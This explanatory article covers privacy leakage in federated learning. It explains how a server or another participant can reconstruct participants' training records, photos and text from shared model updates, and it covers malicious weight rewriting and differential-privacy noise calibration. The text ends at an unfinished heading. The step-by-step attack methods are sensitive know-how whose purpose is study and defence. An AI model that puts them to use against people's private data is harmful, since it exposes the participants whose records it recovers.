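# Privacy leakage from shared model parameters in federated training, and dividing a privacy budget among layers

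## What federated training sends to the server, and what a privacy budget is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends the result, a *model update*, to a central server, which combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type on their phones are good training data, but the text can include passwords.

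In federated training, the photos and text stay on the phone, but the phone sends the server updates computed from them. Someone who reads an update can sometimes reconstruct the data, an attack known as *gradient inversion*. One family of defences adds random noise to the updates, in an amount that depends on a *privacy budget*. Some of these defences give each layer of the neural network its own portion of the budget, often on the assumption that layers near the input leak more. Judging such a defence requires knowing precisely what an update contains, who can read it and what the budget bounds.

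### One round of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights so that the error on the training data falls, and the *gradient* gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error most. (By mathematical convention the gradient points uphill, so the formulas below subtract it.) McMahan and colleagues' procedure runs in rounds:

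1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current weights, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen participant $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, starting from $w_t$, and ends with slightly different weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The participant sends $w_{t+1}^k$ back.
4. The server averages what it receives, counting each participant in proportion to its number of examples: $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$, where $n$ is the total.

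In the simplest version, FedSGD, each participant computes a single gradient $g_k$ over all its data and takes one step, $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. The shared model is the same whether participants send their gradients and the server takes the step, or participants take the step and the server averages their weights. Because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one, both methods give $w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$.

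It makes no difference to privacy either. The server sent out $w_t$ and so can subtract:

$$g_k = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}^k}{\eta}.$$

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) observe in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* that sending whole models is equivalent in practice to sending gradients. If the server sends a weight as 0.500 and a participant returns it as 0.497 with a learning rate of 0.01, its gradient was 0.3. A similar calculation works for the running averages that many image models keep of the mean and variance of their internal signals, which participants often send too. With default settings, the new average is 90% the server's old value and 10% the value computed from the participant's data. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) undo this blend in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and recover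 the participant's statistics exactly.

One gradient step per round is slow, because each round costs communication. McMahan and colleagues therefore let participants take many steps before replying, a scheme they named Federated Averaging (FedAvg), and cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. A participant with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and passes over its data 20 times takes 240 steps. Subtraction now gives the server only the total,

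$$w_t - w_{t+1}^k = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{240} g^{(i)},$$

and each gradient after the first comes from intermediate weights that the server never saw. That makes the attacker's job harder. It does not turn the update into something other than a function of the participant's data, and the purpose of the extra steps was to save bandwidth.

Whether the participants are many phones or a few banks or hospitals, each sends weights or changes in weights to whoever coordinates the training. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) also describes a version without a coordinator, in which participants exchange parameters directly, so other participants can read what otherwise only the server could.

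### Why each layer has its own gradient

Layer $l$ multiplies its input $x_{l-1}$, a list of numbers, by its own table of weights $W_l$ to get $z_l = W_l x_{l-1}$. It then applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to produce its output, $x_l = \phi(z_l)$. The input to the first layer, $x_0$, is the data record itself. The *forward pass* runs this calculation from the bottom layer to the top, where the model's prediction is compared with the right answer to compute an error.

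The *backward pass* then runs from the top down. For each layer it computes an error signal $e_l$, the amount by which the final error would change if $z_l$ changed a little. A layer's error signal depends on the one above it, $e_l = \phi'(z_l) \odot (W_{l+1}^\top e_{l+1})$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient of layer $l$ is the product of its error signal and its input:

$$G_l = e_l \, x_{l-1}^\top.$$

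The weight that connects input $j$ to unit $i$ has the gradient $e_i x_j$. The participant averages these products over a batch of examples.

McMahan and colleagues' paper gave an early warning that follows from the product. Suppose the input is a list with one entry for every word in the dictionary, and each entry is zero unless the user typed that word. A zero input gives a zero gradient, so the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal which words the user typed. They thought a sum of many gradients from a dense network would be harder to attack, but added that attacks were still possible.

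An update contains a gradient for every layer, and some of these gradients have far more entries than others. One of McMahan and colleagues' test networks, a small classifier of handwritten digits, has 199,210 parameters. The first layer, which connects 784 pixels to 200 units, has 157,000 of them, the second has 40,200 and the last has 2,010.

The bottom layers take the data itself as input, but their gradients do not necessarily leak the most. For the forward pass, there is a theorem that processing can only lose information, so the output of layer two cannot hold more about the record than the output of layer one. Mo and colleagues point out that this argument does not carry over to gradients. Every $G_l$ contains an error signal from above, which depends on the right answer and on how the record affected all the other layers.

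### Who can read the updates

The attacker in most of this research is the server. An *honest-but-curious server* follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. Under Valadi and colleagues' definition, it does not alter the model, the error function or the training procedure. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, anyone with full access to the server can see every message it receives in every round. Unless the participants use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of their updates, these messages show each participant's update separately, layer by layer.

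A *malicious server* also tampers with the model. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the server rewrites weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) before sending the model out, choosing values that make the returned gradients easier to decode. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that participants apply whatever weights they receive without checking them, but that the server may not add layers or swap the nonlinear functions. Judging risk from an attack's results requires knowing how much tampering the attack needs. *TIGER* (2026) notes that a malicious server can extract far more than an honest-but-curious one, but that participants who can audit the model or the protocol may catch it. An honest-but-curious server does not alter the model, so there is no tampering for an audit to find.

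Other participants see less than the server does, because they receive only the shared model, in the rounds they take part in. One participant's contribution is hard to isolate in an average over thousands, but if there are only two, each can subtract its own contribution to get the other's. The Swedish privacy regulator considered roughly this case when two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. According to Valadi and colleagues, the regulator concluded that locally trained weights might contain sensitive information and that one participant's private data could be reconstructed from them, though not easily. The project was not extended. The regulator has since become more open to federated training, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

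Private information can also leak to people who see only the finished model. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (CDEI, 2024), part of a joint British and American government series, distinguishes *input privacy*, which protects the updates during training, from *output privacy*, which limits what the trained model reveals. Encrypting the updates does not improve output privacy. Noise can help with both, depending on who adds it and when.

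### The definition of differential privacy

McMahan and colleagues were right that an update never contains more information than the raw data and usually contains much less. "Usually much less" is hard to build on, however, and differential privacy replaces it with a bound. Take any randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$, for instance "compute the update, add noise, send it". Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if one is the other plus a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

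$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

The guarantee for a given $\varepsilon$ is easiest to understand through *membership inference*, an attack that tries to decide whether a record was in the training data. If we ignore $\delta$ and the attacker starts at 50% confidence, seeing the output can raise that confidence to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97% for $\varepsilon = 8$. Real attacks may never come near the 99.97% limit, but a formal guarantee that weak is almost meaningless.

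The guarantee also holds after any later processing of the output, so an attacker can apply any reconstruction method to the noisy update, including one not yet invented, without weakening the bound. Differential privacy does not hide patterns in the population. If the data show that smokers get lung cancer, a differentially private model can show it too, because the pattern would remain if any one smoker were removed from the data.

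### How much noise

The noise has to be large enough to hide one record, so the first thing to establish is how much one record can matter. The *sensitivity* $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between the results on two neighbouring datasets, with distance measured as ordinary straight-line length. Gradients have no natural maximum length, so the sensitivity of a raw gradient is unbounded. The remedy is *clipping*, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, write as

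$$\bar g = \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert_2 / C)}.$$

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than the bound $C$ to length $C$ and leaves the others unchanged. Adding or removing one clipped gradient then changes the sum of gradients by at most $C$, so the sum's sensitivity is $C$. If the privacy definition instead allows *replacing* a record, the sensitivity doubles to $2C$, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. Papers differ on which definition they use, so the factor of two is easy to miss.

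The Gaussian mechanism then adds independent, normally distributed noise to every coordinate. The textbook rule for its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The formula gives $\sigma = \sqrt{2 \ln 125{,}000} \approx 4.84$ for a clipping bound of 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With a clipping bound of 0.5, $\sigma$ would be 2.42. The ratio $\sigma/\Delta$, called the *noise multiplier*, is 4.84 in both cases because the budget determines it.

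The rule is somewhat wasteful here and unsafe elsewhere. Its proof covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition, which uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\, \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) \le \delta.$$

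Solving it numerically for the same example gives $\sigma \approx 3.73$, which provides the same guarantee with 41% less variance. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the textbook rule adds too little noise. It gives $\sigma \approx 0.48$ where the exact condition requires 0.50, so the true $\delta$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$, more than twice the intended value. Anyone who calibrates with the textbook rule and reports a large $\varepsilon$ has therefore claimed a guarantee that does not hold. *Mind the Gap* (2026) draws noise from a mixture of Gaussians, some of them centred away from zero, and needs less noise than the exactly calibrated Gaussian, mainly when $\varepsilon$ is large.

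The standard deviation of 4.84 applies to every weight, while the bound of 1 applies to the whole gradient. Over the 199,210 weights of the digit classifier, the noise vector has a length of about $4.84 \times \sqrt{199{,}210} \approx 2{,}160$, against a signal of at most 1. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) warns that larger models need more noise, which is true of the noise vector's total length. The noise per weight does not grow with the model, but the total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. Training still works only because the noise is added to a sum over many records or participants, whose signals add up while the noise stays the same.

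### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

In *central differential privacy*, the server adds the noise. The *Differential Privacy* documentation for Flower, an open-source federated learning framework, gives the usual procedure: clipping each participant's whole update, combining the updates, and adding Gaussian noise to the result. This approach needs the least noise, as NIST, the US standards institute, explains, but everyone must trust the server. It gives no protection against an honest-but-curious server, because the server has the clean updates before it adds noise.

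In *local differential privacy* each participant adds noise before sending its update, which makes the average much noisier than if the server added the noise. Suppose 100 participants send updates with a clipping bound of 1, and the noise is set by the textbook rule to give each participant $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In the central case, the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 to the sum, which becomes 0.048 per weight in the average. In the local case, a participant's output must look much the same for *any* data it might have held, so the sensitivity is 2 and each participant adds noise of 9.69. Averaging over 100 participants reduces that only to 0.97, twenty times the central figure. The successful local deployments that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists rely on very large numbers of participants and reports, up to a billion for Snap's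 spam classifier.

Neighbouring datasets have so far differed by one record, which makes the record the unit of protection. The unit can also be everything one participant holds, which gives a stronger guarantee. A participant can provide either guarantee by adding noise before it sends its update. For example, a hospital might clip each patient's gradient separately and add enough noise to hide one patient from the server, or clip its whole update and add enough noise to hide its entire dataset.

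Hiding one patient may be the right guarantee for a hospital, but hiding one record is seldom enough for a phone, because all the records belong to the same person. With $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for one record weakens to $\varepsilon = 600$ for 600 records, which is too weak to be useful. *Attribute inference*, in which an attacker infers a property the model was never trained to predict, such as the owner's sex, exploits what those records have in common, so removing one message still leaves the other 599 as evidence. An $\varepsilon$ therefore cannot be compared with others unless it is reported with the unit it protects, such as one record or one person.

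## Reading training data directly from one layer's gradient

A server can use a single division to recover a training record from the update to one common type of layer. The layer must have biases and be *fully connected*, meaning that every unit receives every input.

### One record

With the bias written out, layer $l$ computes $z_l = W_l x_{l-1} + b_l$. Raising the bias of unit $i$ a little raises $z_i$ by the same amount, so the gradient of the bias is the error signal $e_i$ itself. The gradient of the weight that connects input $j$ to unit $i$ is still $e_i x_j$. The update contains both numbers, and their ratio is the input:

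$$\frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i} = \frac{e_i\, x_j}{e_i} = x_j \qquad (e_i \neq 0).$$

Suppose a participant trains a unit with weights $(1, -1, 2)$ and a bias of 0.1 on the record $(0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$, whose label is 1. The unit outputs $0.2 - 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.6$. With squared error, the error signal is $2 \times (0.6 - 1) = -0.8$, so the participant sends weight gradients of $(-0.16, -0.56, -0.40)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.8$. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient and recovers the record, $(0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$. It also knows the weights and bias, so it can recompute the output of 0.6 and solve $2 \times (0.6 - y) = -0.8$ to get the label, $y = 1$.

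Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out early that updates can leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, and they proposed encrypting the updates. Duan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSGD*, restate the earlier paper's derivation of this leak for a single unit.

The derivation holds wherever the layer sits in the network, but the division returns that layer's input, which is the raw record only if the layer is the first. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that standard image networks such as ResNet and VGG have their fully connected layers near the end, after many convolutional layers. In these networks, the division gives the server features computed from the photo. An attacker who wants the photo must still search for an image that produces those features, and the search can fail. *MAUI*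 (2025) shows three such searches for one photo, using features from a trained ResNet-50, and all three ended in the wrong image.

Clipping does not stop the division from recovering the record, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which cancels. Removing the bias helps only a little, because the weight gradient $(-0.16, -0.56, -0.40)$ is still the record times an unknown constant. Duan and colleagues propose rescaling each unit's gradient to length one, but the result is still parallel to the input, so any protection has to come from averaging several such gradients, which they also do. Noise makes the division much less accurate. The gradient in the example has a length of 1.07, so a clipping bound of 1 shrinks the bias gradient to a magnitude of 0.75. The noise calculated earlier for $\varepsilon = 1$ has a standard deviation of 4.84, more than six times that magnitude.

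### A batch of records

Participants usually average gradients over a batch, and the division then returns a weighted mix of the inputs:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e_j}{\sum_k e_k},$$

where $e_j$ is now the unit's error signal for record $j$. Add a second record to the example, $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$, with a right answer of 1.9. The unit outputs 1.7 and the error signal is $-0.4$. The averaged weight gradients are $(-0.26, -0.30, -0.28)$, the averaged bias gradient is $-0.6$, and the ratio is $(0.43, 0.50, 0.47)$. That is two thirds of the first record plus one third of the second. It looks like a perfectly good record, but it belongs to nobody.

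Many networks undo this protection because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When a record leaves a unit at zero, small changes to the weights don't change its output, so that record adds nothing to the unit's gradient. A ReLU unit with weights $(-1, 1, 0)$ and zero bias gets 0.5 from the first record and $-0.8$ from the second, so it fires only for the first. Averaging over the two records halves both its weight gradient and its bias gradient, so their ratio is still exactly the first record, $(0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$. Duan and colleagues credit Pan and colleagues with showing that gradients of whole batches leak records when some units fire for only one record.

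Even when no unit isolates a record, each unit's row of the gradient matrix is a mix of the same few inputs in different proportions. This is of limited use to an attacker for photos but very useful for text, because the attacker can list every word the participant might have typed and test each one.

### Text

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. If the model uses the table only for this lookup, the gradient is non-zero only in the rows of tokens that occurred in the data, so the server can list those tokens. This is the dictionary leak that McMahan and colleagues warned about. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovered 866 of the 921 tokens in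 the data, with no false positives, from Pythia-160M, a small model of this type.

Many smaller models, including those most likely to run on phones, reuse the embedding table to predict the next token, so every row gets some gradient. With GPT-2, which shares its table this way, Shrikanth and colleagues still found 875 of 906 tokens, but they had to keep the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients, and about four out of five of those candidates were wrong.

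A list of tokens does not give their order, and a participant might not send the embedding gradient at all. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) needs only the gradients of the first two attention layers, the layers in which a token's representation draws on other tokens, and an honest-but-curious server can run it. Each token enters the first attention layer as a vector of $d$ numbers, 768 in the case of GPT-2. If the batch has $b$ tokens in total and $b$ is smaller than $d$, all the mixes in the gradient lie in a subspace of only $b$ dimensions. Provided the error signals are not degenerate, that subspace contains the vectors of the true tokens, and a vector unrelated to them has no chance of lying exactly in it. The attack proceeds as follows:

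1. The server computes the subspace from the first attention layer's gradient.
2. It takes every token in the vocabulary at every position, computes the vector that would enter the layer, and keeps those whose distance from the subspace is almost zero.
3. It joins the surviving tokens into sentences, starting with the first word. In a model that reads left to right, the vector entering the second attention layer at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens. The server therefore tries each surviving token as the next word and keeps the ones whose vector fits the second layer's gradient.

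For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first layer's test cut about 50,000 candidates for the opening word to fewer than 300. Adding the second layer's test left exactly the 32 correct ones. *DAGER* measures success with ROUGE-1, the overlap between recovered and true words, on which 100 is perfect. These are the scores on sentences from film reviews:

| Model | Dimensions $d$ | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
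|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The attack on GPT-2 fails once the batch has about as many tokens as the model has dimensions, because the mixes then fill the whole space and every token passes the test. Larger models have more dimensions and so leak larger batches, although attacking a batch of 128 on LLaMa-2 took over two hours. Local training gave little protection. When a participant with 16 sentences made ten passes over them in batches of four (40 steps), the server still scored 95.4. A higher learning rate lowered the score to 84.2.

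The attack is weaker on models such as BERT, which process text in both directions. In these models, every vector in the second layer depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to search through combinations of words. With eight film-review sentences, the attack scored 37.1.

Later work has tried to address three of *DAGER*'s limits, one of which is the amount of computation it needs. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tries to reduce this by searching for the few candidate sentences whose gradients together best explain the update, and reports its largest gains on long sequences and large batches.

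*DAGER* is also sensitive to noise, because its yes-or-no test has such a tight tolerance that a tiny disturbance pushes the true tokens outside it. *TIGER* starts from random vectors, adjusts them until they lie as close as possible to the subspaces of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest tokens. On Gemma-3-4B with one 16-token sequence, noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ cut *DAGER*'s score from 93.7 to zero. *TIGER* still scored 97.4, and 71.1 with a hundred times more noise. With eight sequences, it scored 19.4 at the heavier noise level.

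These experiments set the noise level directly instead of deriving it from an $\varepsilon$, so they do not show that the attack beats any particular budget. They also test noise only up to $10^{-3}$, while the model's accuracy on a question-answering test held up until the noise exceeded $10^{-2}$, so a defender could have added ten times more noise than *TIGER* was tested against. The comparison does establish that *DAGER*'s collapse under noise was a weakness of *DAGER* and a poor measure of the protection that noise gives.

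The two papers also report different results for low-precision arithmetic. *TIGER* reports that *DAGER* scores zero when the gradients have only 16 bits per number, while *DAGER* reports scores over 99 for 16-bit LLaMa models. The tests used different models, and the tolerances may have mattered as well.

Finally, Shrikanth and colleagues exceed the limit of $d$ tokens with an attack by another participant. The attacker subtracts successive versions of the shared model to get the round's average gradient, then removes its own contribution to get the average over everyone else. It generates likely sentences from the recovered tokens, computes the gradient each would have produced, and accepts a sentence only if that gradient appears in the average at a consistent strength. It then subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients and repeats the process to find sentences with fainter gradients.

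With four participants, 32 sentences each and 16 tokens per sentence, the averaged gradient covered 2,048 tokens, well over Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. The first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false positives. With four times as many sentences, the recovery rate fell to about 40%, and with heavier averaging it approached zero. The full method also needs a particular arrangement of layers. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct. Clipping made no difference. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped the attack completely, but the same was true of *DAGER* until *TIGER*.

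### A server that rewrites the model

An honest-but-curious server depends on chance for some unit to fire for one record alone, but a malicious server can choose the weights so that this happens. *No More Guessing* does this for tables of numbers, such as income or housing records, and also solves the problem of recognizing a failed reconstruction in such data. A person can see that a reconstructed photo is garbled, but nobody can tell by looking that $(0.43, 0.50, 0.47)$ is a mix of two people.

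The server gives every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each unit fires for records whose weighted sum exceeds a different threshold. These thresholds divide the records into slices by weighted sum. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring units cancels the contributions of records that fire both, leaving only those of the records in the slice between the two thresholds. For the contributions to cancel exactly, the server also sets the later layers so that their ReLU units behave the same way for every record. If a slice holds one record, dividing the weight part of the gradient difference by the bias part gives that record.

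To check that the slice holds only one record, the server sends the model out again with more thresholds inside the slice and random new weights in the last layer, which change every record's error signal. A lone record gives the same vector as before, apart from its scale. Two records that still share a slice give a mix of their vectors in new proportions, so the old mix is no longer a multiple of the new one. In general, the server tests whether the old slice's vector is a linear combination of the vectors from the new, thinner slices. If it is, the server has separated the records and can decode them. Otherwise, it divides the slices further and repeats the test.

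Against a participant with 2,048 records from the US census dataset ACS Income, this attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and confirmed them all in the twelfth. It also recovers the value the model was learning to predict. An earlier attack based on the same slicing needed 20 rounds, even when given how close together the records lay. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and could not tell them apart. The full recovery assumes a fully connected network, which is common for tabular data, and one gradient step on all the participant's data.

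Participants who fine-tune a large model often train only small added modules, called adapters, and keep the rest of the model fixed. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, CVPR 2025) shows that this is not safe if the server supplies the pretrained model, although some researchers had thought it safer because participants send far fewer numbers. The attack targets image models that cut each picture into patches. The server sets the fixed layers so that every patch passes through them almost unchanged and reaches the adapters as if they were the model's first layer.

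The remaining obstacle is that an adapter has at most about 64 units to attack, compared with 3,072 in an ordinary layer of the same model. Sami and colleagues spread the attack over many adapters. Each adapter responds only to patches from a chosen position in the picture whose values fall within a chosen range, and the server then recovers the patch from the ratio of gradients. Smaller adapters only increase the number of rounds the server needs. The attack recovered large batches from three standard datasets of small images.

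Small modules can also leak training data to an honest-but-curious server. *DAGER* scored 94 to 95 on updates from LoRA, which trains a compact correction to each weight table, though the correction was fairly large. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks image models fine-tuned with LoRA.

### Whether participants can notice

The participant can inspect the altered model before training on it. Wang and Li sort the known attacks by how easy they are to spot. The crudest insert a new fully connected layer at the front of the network. Standard software either reports an error when the weights do not match the participant's own copy of the network, or ignores the extra layer, so these attacks can fail even if no one is looking for them. Others set convolutional filters to the identity, so that the image reaches a later fully connected layer intact. A participant can find these by checking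 whether one entry in a filter is far larger than the rest.

In a more general check, the participant takes each layer and divides the length of the largest single-record gradient by the sum of the lengths of the others. A value above 1 suggests that the server has arranged for one record to dominate. The check can miss attacks that extract many records at once. When Wang and Li ran such an attack using an inserted layer, the values stayed close to 0, although the weights showed an obvious repeating pattern.

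The same kind of inspection should catch the tabular attack, whose first layer consists of 1,000 units with identical weights. The adapter attack also leaves detectable signs, because it needs attention layers that pass their input through unchanged. But a participant who has only the server's copy of the pretrained model has no other copy to compare it with.

SEER is much harder to detect. Its server trains the model's weights together with a secret decoder, so the weights contain no handmade patterns to find, and it can extract an image from a batch of 512 while keeping its score on the gradient check low. *MAUI* also requires its weights to pass the participants' anomaly detection, and it uses only the gradients of the final classification layer.

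Wang and Li argue that an attack cannot be both very effective and well hidden under realistic conditions. They object that SEER depends on participants taking a single training step before they reply, and on batch normalisation, a component that mixes statistics across a batch and that federated systems often avoid. SEER would therefore probably struggle in many deployments, but a hospital whose image model uses batch normalisation cannot rely on that objection.

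They also write that differential privacy, as commonly used, fails against SEER. But if a participant clips each record's gradient and adds the noise itself, the privacy bound holds whatever weights a malicious server sends. If SEER succeeds against this defence, the noise was too weak to give a small $\varepsilon$.

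## Reconstructing training data by matching gradients

The division in the previous section recovers the input of one fully connected layer, which in most image networks is a list of features rather than the photo. In a more general attack, the attacker uses the gradients of all layers to search for an input that would have produced the participant's update.

### The search

An honest-but-curious server has everything the search needs. It sent out the weights $w_t$, it knows the error function, and it received the participant's gradient $g$. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, gave the procedure:

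1. Fill an image of the right size with random noise, and pick a random label.
2. Run the shared model on this guess, forward and backward, to get the gradient it would have produced.
3. Measure the distance between that gradient and $g$.
4. Work out how the distance would change if each pixel changed a little, and shift every pixel in the direction that reduces it. Do the same for the label.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance stops falling.

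Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the data. The objective is

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla_w L(x', y'; w_t) - g \rVert^2 .$$

The single unit from the previous section has weights $(1, -1, 2)$ and a bias of 0.1, and the participant sent weight gradients of $(-0.16, -0.56, -0.40)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.8$. Suppose an attacker who knows that the label is 1 guesses the record $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The unit outputs 1.1 for this guess, which gives weight gradients of $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and a bias gradient of 0.2. The squared distance between these gradients and the real ones is 1.75. One gradient descent step on this distance, with a step size of 0.01, moves the guess to $(0.43, 0.57, 0.36)$ and reduces the distance to 0.12. Further steps lead to the true record, $(0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$. For one unit, dividing the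 weight gradients by the bias gradient is much quicker, but the search also works on layers where that division isn't possible.

### The first two versions

Step 4 differentiates a gradient, so it needs the network's second derivatives. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so Zhu, Liu and Han replaced the ReLUs in their image network, a ResNet-56, with smooth sigmoids. They also removed the strides, which make a layer skip positions and shrink the image. All their experiments used freshly initialised random weights.

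Under these conditions they recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photos and faces almost exactly. The mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that generated lookalike images. For text, they searched over the vectors that represent tokens inside BERT, then looked up the nearest real token. After 30 iterations, three sentences from a conference website were readable apart from a few errors in word pieces.

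Geiping and colleagues changed the objective in 2020. As a model gets better at its task, its gradients become shorter, and a squared distance is sensitive to length. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, and added a term that favours smooth images:

$$\min_{x'} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g', g \rangle}{\lVert g' \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(x'),$$

where $g'$ is the gradient of the guess. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so random speckle costs a lot and a natural photo costs little. The number $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts. Clipping a whole update does nothing against this objective, since it changes the length of $g$ and leaves the direction alone.

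According to Valadi and colleagues, this version gave much better reconstructions and worked on higher-resolution images and ResNet networks. Reconstruction quality depends heavily on the initial weights. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (USENIX Security 2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues reran the attack on a ResNet-18 with 20 images from each of two datasets. They scored the results by PSNR, a logarithmic measure on which ten more decibels mean a mean squared error ten times smaller. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the attack averaged 37.9 dB with one common way of drawing the initial weights and 22.7 dB with another, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 3 and 19 brightness levels out of 255. On face photos, the average was 18.9 dB at best and 11.2 dB when the weights came from a model already trained on other data. At 11.2 dB, the typical error is about 70 levels and little of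 the face is left.

### What makes matching harder

When a participant computes an update from several examples, matching it may not recover them, because many different batches can have the same average gradient. In the previous section's two-record example, the mixed record $(0.43, 0.50, 0.47)$ with label 1.27 produces exactly the participant's update, so the search can reach a distance of zero on the wrong answer. Even an attacker who knows there were two records cannot determine them from the update alone, because it contains four numbers and the records contain six.

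Batches are harder to recover than single images, even though a real network sends millions of gradient entries, which by count should be enough to determine the pixels of a few photos. Zhu, Liu and Han found that their procedure converged too slowly on batches. They suspected the cause was that the same images in any order give the same gradient, which pulls the guesses in conflicting directions. Updating one image at a time worked, but larger batches needed more iterations.

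In FedAvg, a participant takes many local training steps, and the server sees only the total change in the weights. The attacker can simulate the participant by running the whole local training on guessed data, comparing the resulting change in weights with the real one, and adjusting the guess. The attacker does not know which examples went into which batch. Valadi and colleagues credit Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) with objectives that give the same value whatever the order. The attack takes considerable computation. For the participant with 600 examples and 240 steps, the attacker would have to adjust 600 guessed images at once and trace the effect of every pixel through 240 training steps.

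The first attacks worked best on untrained networks, but participants often start from a pretrained one. Zhu, Yang and colleagues link part of the difficulty to zeros in the gradient. Across their starting weights, the number of zero entries correlated negatively with reconstruction quality, at $-0.48$ on CIFAR-10 and $-0.68$ on faces. They therefore search in two stages. The first matches only the gradient's direction, once over all its entries and once over the non-zero ones, and produces a blurred image. The second adds a weighted sum of absolute differences to match the sizes of the entries and bring out detail.

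With the starting weights that had troubled earlier attacks, this raised the score on the CIFAR datasets from 25.4 to as much as 47.7 dB. The reported gain is 200%, though 47.7 is 88% more than 25.4. The improvement is still large, since the typical pixel error falls from about 14 brightness levels to 1, which is too small to see.

Batch normalisation rescales each internal signal using its mean and variance. In training mode, the layer computes these from the participant's current images, so changing one pixel changes how everything else is rescaled. This makes the gradient a more complicated function of the image. In inference mode, the layer uses fixed averages, which removes this complication.

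Valadi and colleagues could not reconstruct images from a standard ResNet-18 in training mode, but could in inference mode. A variant of the same size that normalises before each convolution leaked images even in training mode. To counter the effect of training mode, attackers add a term to the objective that penalises guesses whose internal means and variances differ from the participant's. If the participant shares its running averages, the server can recover these values exactly, as the first section explained. On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, this raised SSIM, a similarity index on which 1 means identical, from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are very low, and the team judged success partly by eye.

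The countermeasure is cheap, since a participant can leave the running averages out of its update. Zhu, Yang and colleagues assume that it does.

### Attacks that start with a picture of the answer

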